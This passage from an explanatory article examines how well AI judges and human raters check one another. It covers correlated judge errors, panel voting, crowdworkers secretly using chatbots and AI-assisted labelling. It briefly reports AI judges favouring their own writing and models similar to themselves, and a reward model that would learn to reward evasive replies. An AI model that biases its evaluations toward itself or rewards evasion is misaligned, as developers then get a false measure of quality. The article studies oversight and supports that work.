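Using a second judge from a different company therefore gives little protection. Among the six frontier judges in the study (these three and three Gemini models from Google), the average correlation was 0.42 between companies and 0.40 within Google. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), which tested 15 small models on rough numerical estimates, also found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. Kim and colleagues, however, found that a shared company had a modest effect.

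A much weaker judge may be more useful than another frontier judge. Hossain and colleagues also tested five small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These models judged pairs correctly only 66% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.07 with frontier judges' errors. Such a model would contradict roughly 55% of a frontier judge's mistakes, more than another frontier judge would, but also about a third of its correct verdicts.

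The weak judge is a real alternative to human raters. If its errors were fully independent, detecting the rise from 10% to 20% in the earlier example would take about 3,600 of its labels per round, compared with 900 from a person. At the prices Lee and colleagues estimated for their summarising experiment, the 3,600 AI labels would cost about $220 and the 900 human labels about $600.

The company has to know how closely the two models' errors are related, but it can't identify an error without knowing the right answer. The figure of 0.07 comes from pairs with trusted labels and may not apply to customer-service replies or to the next version of either model. Hossain and colleagues recommend keeping a small set of trusted examples to measure shared mistakes. A company that does this can get most of its labels from AI models, but it still needs some trusted labels from another source.

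### Panels of AI judges

Companies and researchers often have several AI judges vote, in the hope that their individual mistakes will cancel. A formula from survey statistics shows how much a panel loses when its members' errors are correlated:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three judges from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the formula gives 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4. The result cannot exceed 1/ρ, about 1.8 here, however many judges a company adds.

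In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models from seven families. The models read pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted the majority choice of 100 people as the right answer. The nine judges provided 2.2 effective votes. Their majority was right on 72.0% of the 1,000 items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where judges were as accurate as these but made independent errors, the majority was right about 94% of the time.

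Kohli tried to improve the panel with the method that recovered the X-ray readers' error rates and with votes weighted by accuracy. On four datasets, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the simulation, even with access to the right answers.

All nine judges gave the same label on 319 items, but on 29 of those the label differed from the human majority. Judges of this quality would almost never do that if their errors were independent, so their unanimity was weaker evidence than it seems. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) describes the same problem on a legal test. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but without an answer key nobody could tell which model was right. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

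Effective votes measure independent information but don't predict accuracy. The panel of Sol, Opus 5 and Grok had only 1.4 effective votes, yet its majority was right 93.3% of the time. A mixed panel of six frontier and five open-weight judges had 3.8 effective votes and was right 91.5% of the time. A company that only wants the best verdict on each pair should therefore prefer the smaller panel, but the mixed panel gives it a better chance of noticing when the frontier judges are wrong.

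It is less clear why the errors are shared. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared judges that grade work against a written rubric and found that they agreed with one another more than with the human labels. It lists shared training, an overly literal reading of the rubric, and unwritten conventions that human raters follow as possible causes. The study's data could not separate these explanations, which would call for different remedies. A company could add a missing convention to the rubric, but it can do little about what other companies used to train their models.

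### Evaluators that favour similar models

Shared mistakes also distort comparisons between models. A judge with no answer key relies on its own knowledge, so it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one. Suppose a judge is wrong about 20 questions out of 100, and two models each answer 70 correctly. On those 20 questions, the first model gives the judge's wrong answer to 12 and the correct answer to 8. The judge accepts the 12 and rejects the 8, for a score of 74%. The second model shares only 4 of the judge's mistakes and answers the other 16 questions correctly, so it scores 58%. The 16-point gap comes entirely from the models' similarity to the judge.

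Kim and colleagues found this pattern when they used models' answers in place of the answer key. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, and underrated more accurate ones. The underrating is a problem for anyone who wants to use an older model to supervise a newer one, because the judge penalises the newer model for being right where the judge is wrong.

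AI judges tend to prefer their own writing, so some leaderboards leave the judge out of the ranking. Goel and colleagues tested whether this is enough. Nine judges marked free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong, and the researchers used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure how similar the judges and models were. A large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, compared with 67% for a Llama model from Meta. On the multiple-choice versions, the Llama model scored 51% and the smaller Qwen model scored 41%.

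All the judges tended to give higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this is legitimate, since accurate models resemble accurate judges. After a correction for accuracy, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge, and it tended to be lower for larger judges. Goel and colleagues note that they have not proved that similarity causes the higher scores. Proving it would require making a model less similar to the judge without making it worse, and nobody has a good way to do this.

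The same bias matters in training with AI feedback, because an evaluator rewards the mistakes it shares with the model it trains. The risk is greatest in the self-grading experiments, where the evaluator and the trained model are the same. Similarity also seems to limit what one model can learn from another's labels. When Goel and colleagues trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, the larger models improved most on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after correcting for the difference in accuracy.

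### The objection that people are unreliable

All of this assumes that human judgment is worth comparing an evaluator with, which some researchers doubt. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) cite two well-known datasets in which human raters agreed with each other only 66% and 63% of the time. People overlook errors in long answers and prefer answers that confirm their false beliefs. In the researchers' own test, people gave inconsistent verdicts on about a third of difficult pairs when the order of the answers was reversed. The best AI judges they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, did so in nearly a quarter of difficult cases.

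One proposal is to test AI judges without human labels by checking whether their verdicts are consistent. Reversing the order of two answers should not change the winner, and a judge that prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A. On 650 questions, the judges that did well on these checks also tended to do well on LLMBar, a benchmark with human labels (the correlation was about 0.8).

Consistency checks are easy to run and catch real faults, but neither of these checks would detect a steady preference for longer answers, because ranking answers from longest to shortest is perfectly consistent. The researchers also needed benchmarks with known answers to show that consistency correlates with accuracy. If future judges became more consistent without becoming more accurate, only a new comparison against known answers would detect it.

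The disagreement formula addresses the complaint about noise more directly. In the example, the person made errors twice as often as the evaluator, but their labels still exposed the change. If the person's error rate were 30% instead of 20%, they would have to label about 2,300 replies per round instead of 900. That is expensive, but the method still works. So even if an AI model is more accurate than people, as the fact-checker in the Google DeepMind study was overall, that isn't a decisive objection to using human raters.

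A stronger version of the objection is that AI and human labels are interchangeable. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 2026) repeated text-classification tasks from 14 political science studies, such as deciding whether a text was about taxes. The three researchers, all PhD students, and 13 language models labelled 100 texts per study using the same written instructions. The researchers measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance.

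In the seven studies where the people agreed most, their average agreement with each other was 0.61, and the agreement of every model except the oldest with them was between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven studies, the people's agreement was 0.28, and the same models' agreement with them was between 0.29 and 0.44. The 165 crowdworkers, who labelled a smaller selection of the texts, agreed with the PhD students less than the models did. The researchers conclude that there is "little empirical basis for preferring attentive human coding on annotation quality alone".

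People and models also had trouble with the same texts. In the studies with higher human agreement, the models matched a given person on about 89% of texts where the other two people agreed, but on only 66% where those two disagreed. Many of these texts were ambiguous. When the researchers rewrote one study's instructions with clearer rules, agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models improved too. Some apparent evaluator errors therefore come from unclear questions, and a company that treated every human label as correct would blame the evaluator for them.

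The human benchmark was not especially demanding, since the three coders had no training for the tasks and did not discuss difficult cases. Nakamura and colleagues say a trained team would probably have agreed more. Results also vary with the task. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced one human rater at a time with a language model and tested whether the group's agreement stayed within a set margin. It did for film ratings, but they could not show the same for the PolitiFact dataset.

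Even if the equivalence holds, equal agreement supports equal accuracy only if the errors are independent. In the studies with low human agreement, the models agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with each other. The disagreement formula predicts this for a model that is more accurate than the people. In the company example, the evaluator disagreed with each person on 26% of replies, while two people with independent errors disagreed with each other on 32%. But a model that had learned people's common mistakes would also agree with them often, and we can't use agreement figures to distinguish the two cases.

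It shows even less about whether AI models can check one another. Even if one model labels as well as one PhD student, three models may be a poorer check than three students, because the second and third models repeat so many of the first one's mistakes. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that people should label a small random sample and then concentrate on texts where AI models disagree. Looking at disagreements is an efficient way to find ambiguous texts, but only the random sample could reveal texts where every model makes the same mistake, like the 29 unanimous errors in Kohli's test.

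People share errors too. Kohli reports 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators on three datasets, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine AI judges. The comparison probably favors the people, because it defines the right answer as the majority view of 100 of them. If most people misread a sentence in the same way, their misreading counts as correct and models that read it properly are marked wrong. The medical study *When Does Consensus Beat Voting?* (2026) warns that human raters who trained at the same institution may share systematic biases.

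People can also share errors with an AI evaluator that learned from them. Anthropic's early crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies, and a reward model trained on their labels would do the same. More labels from the same crowdworkers, under the same instructions, would have matched the reward model's preference and so not revealed the error. Likewise, if both people and evaluators overrate long answers, a comparison between them will understate the problem. A developer who suspects a shared bias needs raters with different instructions or expertise, or a measurement that doesn't depend on preference, such as checking an answer's claims against a source.

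Raters can also give up their independence by handing the task to a language model, as some crowdworkers do. Nakamura and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their crowdworkers' task to make this harder. A label produced by a language model would be recorded as human but would be no more independent of an AI evaluator than another AI judge's verdict.

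## Crowdworkers who use language models to do their tasks

A contaminated label is one that a dataset lists as human although an AI model produced some or all of it. Many human labels come from crowdwork platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Prolific, where people complete short online tasks for small payments. Workers who finish faster earn more per hour, and a chatbot can do many of these tasks in seconds. Estimates of how often workers use chatbots range from 1% to more than 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the platform, the task and what the researchers counted.

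### Summaries on Mechanical Turk and Prolific

One of the first estimates of how many crowdworkers use language models for their tasks came about six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) paid Mechanical Turk workers a dollar to summarise the abstract of a medical paper in about 100 words. They chose this task because it is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. They received 48 summaries from 44 workers and kept 46 after removing duplicates.

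GPTZero, an off-the-shelf detector, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had ChatGPT write, so they trained their own detector. They gave it 320 summaries by ChatGPT and 128 by people who had done the same task for a study published in 2019, before such chatbots existed. The detector correctly classified 99% of the summaries not used in training.

The detector gives each summary a probability of being AI-written, so the number it labels as AI-written depends on the chosen cut-off. With a cut-off of 50%, it labelled 21 of the 46 summaries as AI-written, or 46%. With a cut-off of 98%, it labelled 15, or 33%. The well-known estimate that 33–46% of workers used a language model is the range between these two results, not a margin of error. The margin of error is much wider because there are so few summaries, and it runs from 20% to 61% across the two cut-offs.

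The task page also recorded what workers typed and pasted, so the researchers could check the detector against this record. Five people wrote their summaries without pasting anything, and the detector labelled all five as human even at its stricter setting. The other 41 summaries all involved some pasting, which proves little by itself because many workers pasted in pieces of the abstract. But 13 of these summaries shared less than 10% of their text with the abstract, and the detector labelled 10 of the 13 as AI-written. Those workers had pasted text from somewhere else, most likely a chatbot.

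A month later, a larger team repeated the task on Prolific, which caters to academic researchers. In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work*, published in *Communications of the ACM* in 2025, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues report that about a third of 161 workers used a language model when the instructions didn't mention AI. They calculated this share from the detector's probabilities in three ways, with results between 33.3% and 35.4%.

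The AI-written summaries were better in one respect, keeping 40% of the abstract's key terms, against 31% for summaries that the detector labelled as human. They were also more alike, scoring 46% on a measure of similarity, against 27% for the human ones. Such summaries may suit a customer who only wants good summaries or a developer who wants training data, but they are less useful as an independent reference, because workers who consult similar models will tend to make similar mistakes.

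Prolific pointed out that the task was designed to make AI use attractive and was not typical of questions on its platform. The company has an obvious interest in saying so (two of its employees co-wrote the study), but more recent evidence supports its claim.

### Counting workers, researchers and answers

Later surveys often asked people directly. Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025), in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses*, found that 34% of participants from an online research platform had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reports that the platform was Prolific and that about 800 people took part. About a quarter used AI sometimes and less than a tenth very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts, and many said they turned to AI when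 a study's instructions were unclear.

This 34% and the third in the summarising study measure different things, though the figures are close. The summarising study estimated the share of answers to one task that involved AI, while the survey counted people who had ever used AI on such questions, whether once or every day.

Surveys of what researchers have seen give less direct evidence. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, mostly in language technology, for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had observed AI-generated ones. The share of answers that were AI-generated could easily be much lower than 44%. If only 1% were AI-generated and all of those were easy to recognise, a researcher who had collected 100 answers would have a 63% chance of having seen at least one.

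The figure could also be too low as a count of affected researchers, since some of the other 56 may have missed AI-generated answers or never looked for them. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60% had observed some. Velutharambath and colleagues add that researchers who worry about the problem were probably more likely to respond. (Nine of the 155 admitted to using generative AI to fill in the survey itself.)

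Some of the highest figures come from particular labs or platforms. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports evidence of AI in up to 45% of submissions to one lab's studies. The evidence included the sentence "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

The choice of platform can matter even more. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran the same five-minute survey about drones on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025. They suspected AI use if a participant copied survey questions and pasted in outside text, pasted text for every open-ended question, or admitted to using AI. On Prolific, 8% of participants met at least one of these criteria, compared with 84% on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, but the gap is too large to be due to chance.

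The 84% figure for Mechanical Turk may partly reflect other kinds of bad data. About 41% of participants there had closely related internet addresses, which could mean that they weren't working independently, while no participants on Prolific had such addresses. Some may also have claimed to use AI because they were clicking answers without reading them. Mechanical Turk had quality problems long before chatbots, so the figure is a poor guide to crowdwork in general, though it is reason not to collect an evaluator's reference labels there.

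### Watching what workers do

Self-reports of AI use depend on honesty and memory, and AI detectors make mistakes. For *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) instead obtained the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least weekly, and records of everything those workers had done on Prolific. They matched the times to see what each person had asked ChatGPT during each task.

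The records covered 712,930 submissions between December 2022 and February 2026. Workers sent ChatGPT a message during 1.76% of them. An AI model read these conversations and judged that ChatGPT had contributed to an answer in 7,100 submissions, or 1.00% of the total. The rate didn't rise during this period. Many workers asked only about particular questions, and 40% of the assisted submissions contained a single exchange with ChatGPT.

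The rate is low even though 68% of the workers had used AI at some point, because each had made about 1,750 submissions on average. 21 workers, 5% of the group, accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Even they seem to have used ChatGPT on only about 6% of their own tasks, judging by how the overall rate falls to 0.40% when the researchers leave them out.

Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers about AI use. When asked directly, 11% said they had ever used AI on a study. A less direct method, in which workers saw a list of statements and reported how many were true of them but not which ones, gave an estimate of 14%. The researchers added a statement about using AI to some workers' lists and used the increase in the average count to estimate the share who had used it.

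Both figures look too low. About 63% of the surveyed workers used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those workers had used it on a study, as in the group that donated their histories, at least 43% of all workers should have answered yes. The donors may have completed more studies than the average worker, and people may forget a single use from two years ago. Still, a gap this large suggests that surveys miss many workers who have used AI. Surveys also don't measure how much of the work AI affects.

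The 1% figure leaves out chatbots other than ChatGPT, although 76.5% of the donors used at least one of them more than once a month. People who rely heavily on AI may also be less willing to share their records, though those who declined to provide their Prolific records used ChatGPT about as much as those who agreed. The AI model that read the conversations agreed with the lead author on 88 of 100 sampled submissions. Its errors can't have hidden a much higher rate of ChatGPT use, because workers sent messages during only 1.76% of submissions.

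The true figure might be two or three times higher because people also use other chatbots, but it would still be far below a third. The summarising studies were therefore probably accurate about summarising but misleading about other tasks on Prolific, where most studies don't ask people to condense a medical abstract into 100 words.

### From summaries to preference labels

None of these studies measured how often raters use AI to choose between two outputs, and there seems to be no published measurement of it. That rate is what matters most for checking an AI evaluator. Raters who copied 1% of the evaluator's answers would barely affect the check described in the last section, but if they copied 40%, the check would need nearly twice as many labels.

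Crowdworkers probably use AI less for preference labels than for summaries. A chatbot can save them the effort of writing 100 words, but clicking on A or B takes almost no effort. A lazy rater can also click at random, which is easier than using a chatbot and, unlike submitting random text, looks the same as doing the task properly.

Raters who only have to click on the better answer still have a reason to use a chatbot when the answers are long. If two answers have 400 words each, a careful rater needs more than three minutes to read them at an ordinary speed, and longer to check any facts. Pasting both into a chatbot and asking which is better takes a few seconds, so a rater may do that to avoid the work of judging them. Sehgal and colleagues found that workers were more likely to use ChatGPT on longer tasks and on better-paid ones.

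Their records also show that people use AI for more than writing. Among the assisted submissions, 52.6% included help with at least one "bounded response", the researchers' term for answers such as a choice, a rating or an exact answer. That is about 0.5% of all submissions. The share of individual bounded answers given with ChatGPT's help is presumably lower still, because many submissions contain a large number of such questions.

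We can't tell from the paper how often crowdworkers used AI for preference labels. The AI model that sorted the conversations had a category for evaluation and annotation, but the researchers merged it with personal experiences and attitudes, and the combined category appears in 55.1% of assisted submissions. They also don't report how many of the 712,930 submissions involved evaluation, which is needed to calculate the rate.

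Xu and Malkin's survey is weak evidence that people who use AI for some questions don't use it for all of them. One multiple-choice question tested whether participants had understood a paragraph. Three current chatbots answered it correctly, but only 67% of the suspected AI users did, compared with 91% of the other participants. The suspected users who got it wrong had evidently not submitted a chatbot's answer. Xu and Malkin suggest that some people use AI for the written questions and then click through the rest without much thought.

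The difference in accuracy may have more to do with the platform than with AI, because 41 of the 46 suspected AI users came from Mechanical Turk and nearly everyone else came from Prolific. Even so, a rater who copies a chatbot does a different kind of damage from a careless one. Random clicks add noise, which a company can offset by collecting more labels as long as the rate of random clicking stays steady. Copied answers repeat a model's mistakes, which makes an evaluator with the same faults look correct.

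It is also unclear how far this applies to the people who label data for AI companies. OpenAI used about 40 selected contractors for InstructGPT, and they may behave differently from workers on an open platform. Contractors who fear losing steady work might be more careful, or they might feel more pressure to work fast. Veselovsky and colleagues expected AI use to spread to multiple-choice tasks soon, if it hadn't already. Three years of records from Prolific don't show an overall increase, but they end in February 2026 and are weak evidence about contractors.

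### Finding copied labels

Copying from a chatbot is harder to detect when workers choose between responses than when they write text. A company can inspect the style of a pasted summary, and the page can record the pasting, but a worker who reads a chatbot's answer in another window and then clicks on a response leaves no such evidence. Web pages can record when someone switches windows, but Xu and Malkin found that this signal missed many suspected AI users and flagged many other people, who may have switched for other reasons.

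Checking many labels from the same person is a more promising way to detect language model use, because a hundred scores may show a pattern that is hard to see in one. *Who's Your Judge?* (2025) defines the detection problem as deciding whether a person or a language model produced a batch of scores, given the scores and the items they belong to.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for detecting crowdworkers' use of language models without an answer key. A company using the method has a chatbot label some of the same items as its workers, then looks for information in the workers' answers that the chatbot's labels don't contain.

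Suppose the chatbot prefers A in 100 comparisons, and two careful workers each choose B in 20 of them, including 15 of the same ones. They both choose B in 15 cases and A in 75, so they agree 90% of the time. If the company compares one worker's answer to a question with the other's answer to a different question, the answers match 68% of the time. The 22-point difference shows that the workers are noticing something about the individual comparisons that the chatbot missed.

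Now suppose that the first worker copies the chatbot and always chooses A. This worker agrees with the careful one on 80% of the comparisons, which would be the worker's score on an ordinary measure of agreement. But their answers also match 80% of the time when they come from different questions, so the score used here, which is the difference between the two rates, is zero.

The researchers tried the method on 10,461 comparisons between chatbot answers that Prolific workers had labelled. Because nobody knows which of these workers cheated, if any did, the researchers replaced some of them with simulated cheaters, who copied GPT-4, clicked at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. A randomly chosen original worker scored higher than a randomly chosen cheater 85% of the time, compared with 65% when the score was simple agreement between workers.

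That is useful for deciding whom to look at more closely, but it isn't good enough to accuse anyone. Some of the original workers scored below the average cheater, perhaps because they had difficult comparisons or because they were cheating. The method works best when the company's chatbot is the same model that the worker copied. With a different model, some of the copied information can look like human insight. A worker who thinks about each question before mixing in the chatbot's answer is harder to catch than one who only copies, although Zhang, Pang and colleagues consider this kind of cheating impractical.

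### False accusations

When fewer workers use AI, a larger share of accusations will be wrong. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-assisted submissions and wrongly flags 5% of the others. If a third of 10,000 submissions involve AI, it flags about 2,670 AI-assisted submissions and 330 honest ones, so nearly nine out of ten accusations are correct. If only 1% involve AI, it flags 80 AI-assisted submissions and 495 honest ones, so about six out of seven accusations are false. A detector that worked well for the summarising task could therefore be unfair to workers on most other tasks, even if its error rates stayed the same.

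Researchers often rely on weaker evidence than this. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 respondents had seen AI use. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast work, with 28 respondents citing each. In response, 17 had rejected submissions, 17 had blocked workers and seven had withheld payment.

Neither sign is reliable. Two researchers in Xu and Malkin's study read the answers and judged how likely it was that AI had written them. They accepted 11 participants whose copying and pasting or own admission pointed to AI use, and suspected six others for whom there was no such evidence. Speed is no better as a guide. In the summarising study on Prolific, workers who admitted to using AI took 22% less time than the others, but the suspected users in the drone survey took a median of ten minutes, against six for everyone else. (The second difference could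 be due to chance.)

On Prolific, researchers seem to miss AI use more often than they wrongly reject work for it. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers approved 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, almost the same share as for unassisted ones. Among assisted submissions to studies whose instructions clearly prohibited AI, researchers approved all 60 for which they had made a payment decision. Prolific offers an AI detector, but it covers only open-ended questions, so it wouldn't help with preference labels. AI agents that complete surveys with no person involved can also pass standard quality checks, though Sehgal and colleagues cite an estimate that such agents make up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms.

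### Warnings and obstacles

If copying is hard to detect, a company might try to prevent it. In their second experiment on Prolific, Veselovsky and colleagues divided 720 workers into nine groups. They asked some groups to summarise the abstract in their own words and explicitly told others not to use AI. They also made copying harder for some groups by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. The table gives the detector's estimates of AI use.

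| Request | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Do not use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

AI use fell by almost half when workers received an explicit instruction not to use AI and also faced an obstacle to using it. The gentler request made no clear difference. The instruction also lowered the quality of the summaries, which kept fewer of the abstract's key terms. This held even for summaries that the detector labelled as human-written, perhaps because workers became nervous about copying phrases from the abstract.

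Warnings may also make people less willing to admit to AI use. Among workers who faced no obstacle to using AI, the share who admitted it fell from 15.8% without a request to avoid it to 3.0% with an explicit instruction not to use it, while the detector's estimate of AI use fell only from 27.6% to 24.0%. The groups were small, and admissions didn't fall in the same way when copy and paste was disabled, so the drop could be partly due to chance. Across the whole experiment, 31 workers left strong evidence of AI use, such as pasted fragments of ChatGPT's web page, and only 11 of them admitted it.

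Disabling copy and paste has a similar drawback, because it removes one of the best signs of AI use. Xu and Malkin tried it on Mechanical Turk and estimated that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used AI. That is far below the 84% in the ordinary version, but they had to use a different method to estimate it. The answers weren't necessarily better. About 29% were useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open question, and 14% had no record of keystrokes, which suggests that some participants had tampered with the page.

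On Prolific, by contrast, asking people not to use AI might be enough for an ordinary survey. Xu and Malkin found no sign of AI use among the 50 people they asked not to use it, while they suspected four of the 50 they didn't ask. But a difference that small could easily be due to chance.

Because a few workers account for most of the AI use, Sehgal and colleagues recommend judging workers on their record across many studies. This also suits preference labels, because only a long series of answers can reveal copying. But in a company with a small team, one worker can affect a large share of the labels. If ten raters do equal amounts of work and one copies everything, a tenth of the labels are contaminated. Some researchers surveyed by Velutharambath and colleagues preferred small in-house groups whose work they could check regularly. Supervised sessions would give still more control, but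 both options cost more than an open platform.

A company can also ask its raters whether they used AI, but those who did probably won't all admit it. Xu and Malkin promised their 150 Prolific participants that admitting to AI use would not affect their pay. None admitted it, although copying and pasting suggested that five had used AI. A company that provides the AI help itself doesn't have to ask, because it can record which raters saw a model's suggestion and on which items.

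## Human labels made with AI assistance

In AI-assisted annotation, a person openly uses a model's evidence, critique or suggested answer when labeling an item. This help can make labels more accurate. But if it comes from the AI evaluator that the labels are meant to check, or from a similar model, the evaluator's mistakes can get into the human labels.

### How a model's mistake gets into a label

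Suppose a customer-service reply tells a customer they have 30 days to return a product, but the company's policy allows only 14. An AI evaluator misses the error and marks the reply as acceptable. Whether a human rater makes the same mistake depends partly on what the company shows them.

The rater may see the evaluator's verdict already filled in and correct it where necessary. If the rater doesn't notice the wrong deadline, the evaluator's mistake becomes the human label. Or the rater may see a critique, a model's list of faults such as an abrupt tone. The critique may be accurate, but a rater who spends a minute thinking about the tone could easily miss the wrong deadline.

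The company can also show raters evidence without a verdict. The model looks up documents and quotes relevant passages, and the rater decides. A rater who sees the returns policy next to the reply will probably catch the mistake, unless the model has quoted an outdated policy or only irrelevant passages.

Finally, the rater can answer before seeing the model's verdict. The verdict then can't influence the first answer, though it may influence the final one. Raters who see a verdict after every reply might also gradually come to judge replies the way the model does, which would make their first answers less independent.

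### Ten ways to help a fact-checker

Jain and colleagues compared several of these workflows at Google DeepMind. They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot, then called Bard, gave users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers judged each sentence, and their majority verdict counted as correct. The AI rater was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro trained on human demonstrations. It split each sentence into claims, searched the web, quoted evidence, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, discarded badly formatted results and took the most common verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with this verdict as the measure of the AI's confidence.

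The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences. Prolific workers without help were right on 75.1%, and the majority vote of several workers was right on 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7%). But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those 280 and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

This division of labour produces better labels but leaves much of the AI's work unchecked. By these figures, the AI made about 236 mistakes, about 125 of them on sentences where its confidence was above the cut-off. Human raters would not see those sentences, so they would miss more than half of the AI's mistakes.

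The team then tested nine kinds of help, each with a separate group of about 70 workers, against a tenth group that had none. Showing workers the AI's search results and quoted evidence, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only kind that clearly improved accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences. The table compares this help with no help and with a fuller version of the AI's output.

| What the rater saw | Accuracy overall | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong | How often the AI seems right, judged by these labels |
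|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% | 58% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% | 62% |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% | 74% |

Jain and colleagues don't report the 45% or the last column, but both follow from their other figures if every rater gave a verdict.

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on them too much. They did better than unassisted raters where the AI was right and much worse where it was wrong, even though the page warned them several times that the AI could be mistaken. Showing only the verdict and the confidence score also caused over-reliance. When raters saw only the verdict, their accuracy where the AI was wrong fell by an amount that could be due to chance.

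The bottom row of the table shows that AI assistance can make labels more accurate but less useful for auditing the model that provided it. The assisted raters were slightly more accurate than unassisted ones (the difference could be due to chance), but they contradicted only about 45% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 61.5% for unassisted raters. A developer who graded the AI by their (assisted) labels would think it was right on 74% of these sentences, but it was right on 60.5%.

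More accurate labels are better for training. Assisted raters also have one advantage in finding mistakes, because about 68% of their disagreements with the AI pointed to a real mistake, compared with 58% for unassisted raters. A company might therefore prefer assisted raters if it wants a short list of sentences to correct, but their labels would give it a badly distorted estimate of how often its evaluator is wrong.

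Showing raters evidence without a verdict avoided this trade-off. Raters became more accurate and caught at least as many of the AI's mistakes as before. In a further experiment with more ratings per sentence, the majority vote of raters who saw only evidence was right on 84.5% of the difficult sentences. Using the AI's verdicts for the rest gave 91.3% accuracy overall. That figure may be slightly too high, because the researchers let workers from earlier rounds take part again and tested the 62% cut-off on the same sentences they had used to choose it.

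### When raters get better

In a later round, the same pool of workers had become more practised, and their accuracy without help on all the sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the 280 difficult sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time without help, and showing them evidence no longer made a clear difference. Showing them everything, including the verdict and the confidence score, reduced their accuracy to 70.0%.

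Unassisted raters had improved since the earlier round, while raters who saw the AI's verdict did about as well as before. The AI's output had not become more misleading, since raters who saw a version without the confidence score in the earlier round had been right 69.8% of the time. When the researchers again combined human majorities with the AI's confident verdicts, overall accuracy was 90.3% when raters had no help, 90.5% when they saw evidence and 88.9% when they saw everything.

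The team also offered some workers a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their ratings right. Unassisted workers with the bonus were right on 67.1% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, compared with 61.4% without it. Workers who could see the AI's reasoning and verdict relied on them too much with or without the bonus.

So a company can't test a form of assistance once and keep using it indefinitely. It has to keep some raters working without assistance, or it won't notice when raters no longer need the help.

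Critiques have produced mixed results too. Jain and colleagues cite research in which CriticGPT, an OpenAI model that points out bugs in code, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than the model alone. In the DeepMind study, showing raters two AI arguments for opposite verdicts, as in a debate, didn't cause over-reliance, but it didn't help either. Raters may have ignored the arguments because they had twice as much text to read as in any other condition.

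### Labels with no correct answer

For preference labels, the benefit of AI help seems to depend on whether a rater can look up the answer. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes collecting preference labels to train reward models, compares several labeling procedures by how often they agree with trusted labels. On uncontroversial comparisons, people without AI tools agreed with the trusted labels 81% of the time, compared with 87% for a procedure that combined a language model with human curation. On potentially controversial comparisons, the figures were 76% and 77%.

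When a question has several reasonable answers, a rater has less reason to reject a plausible suggestion. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured the effect with 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination during the pandemic. Workers recruited through Prolific tagged each excerpt with any themes that applied, such as mistrust of vaccines, and a tag counted if at least three of five workers chose it. Some workers had no help, while others saw tags from GPT-4, either as a line of text or as highlighted answers. The full experiment had 410 participants and also covered a second model and a second set of conversations.

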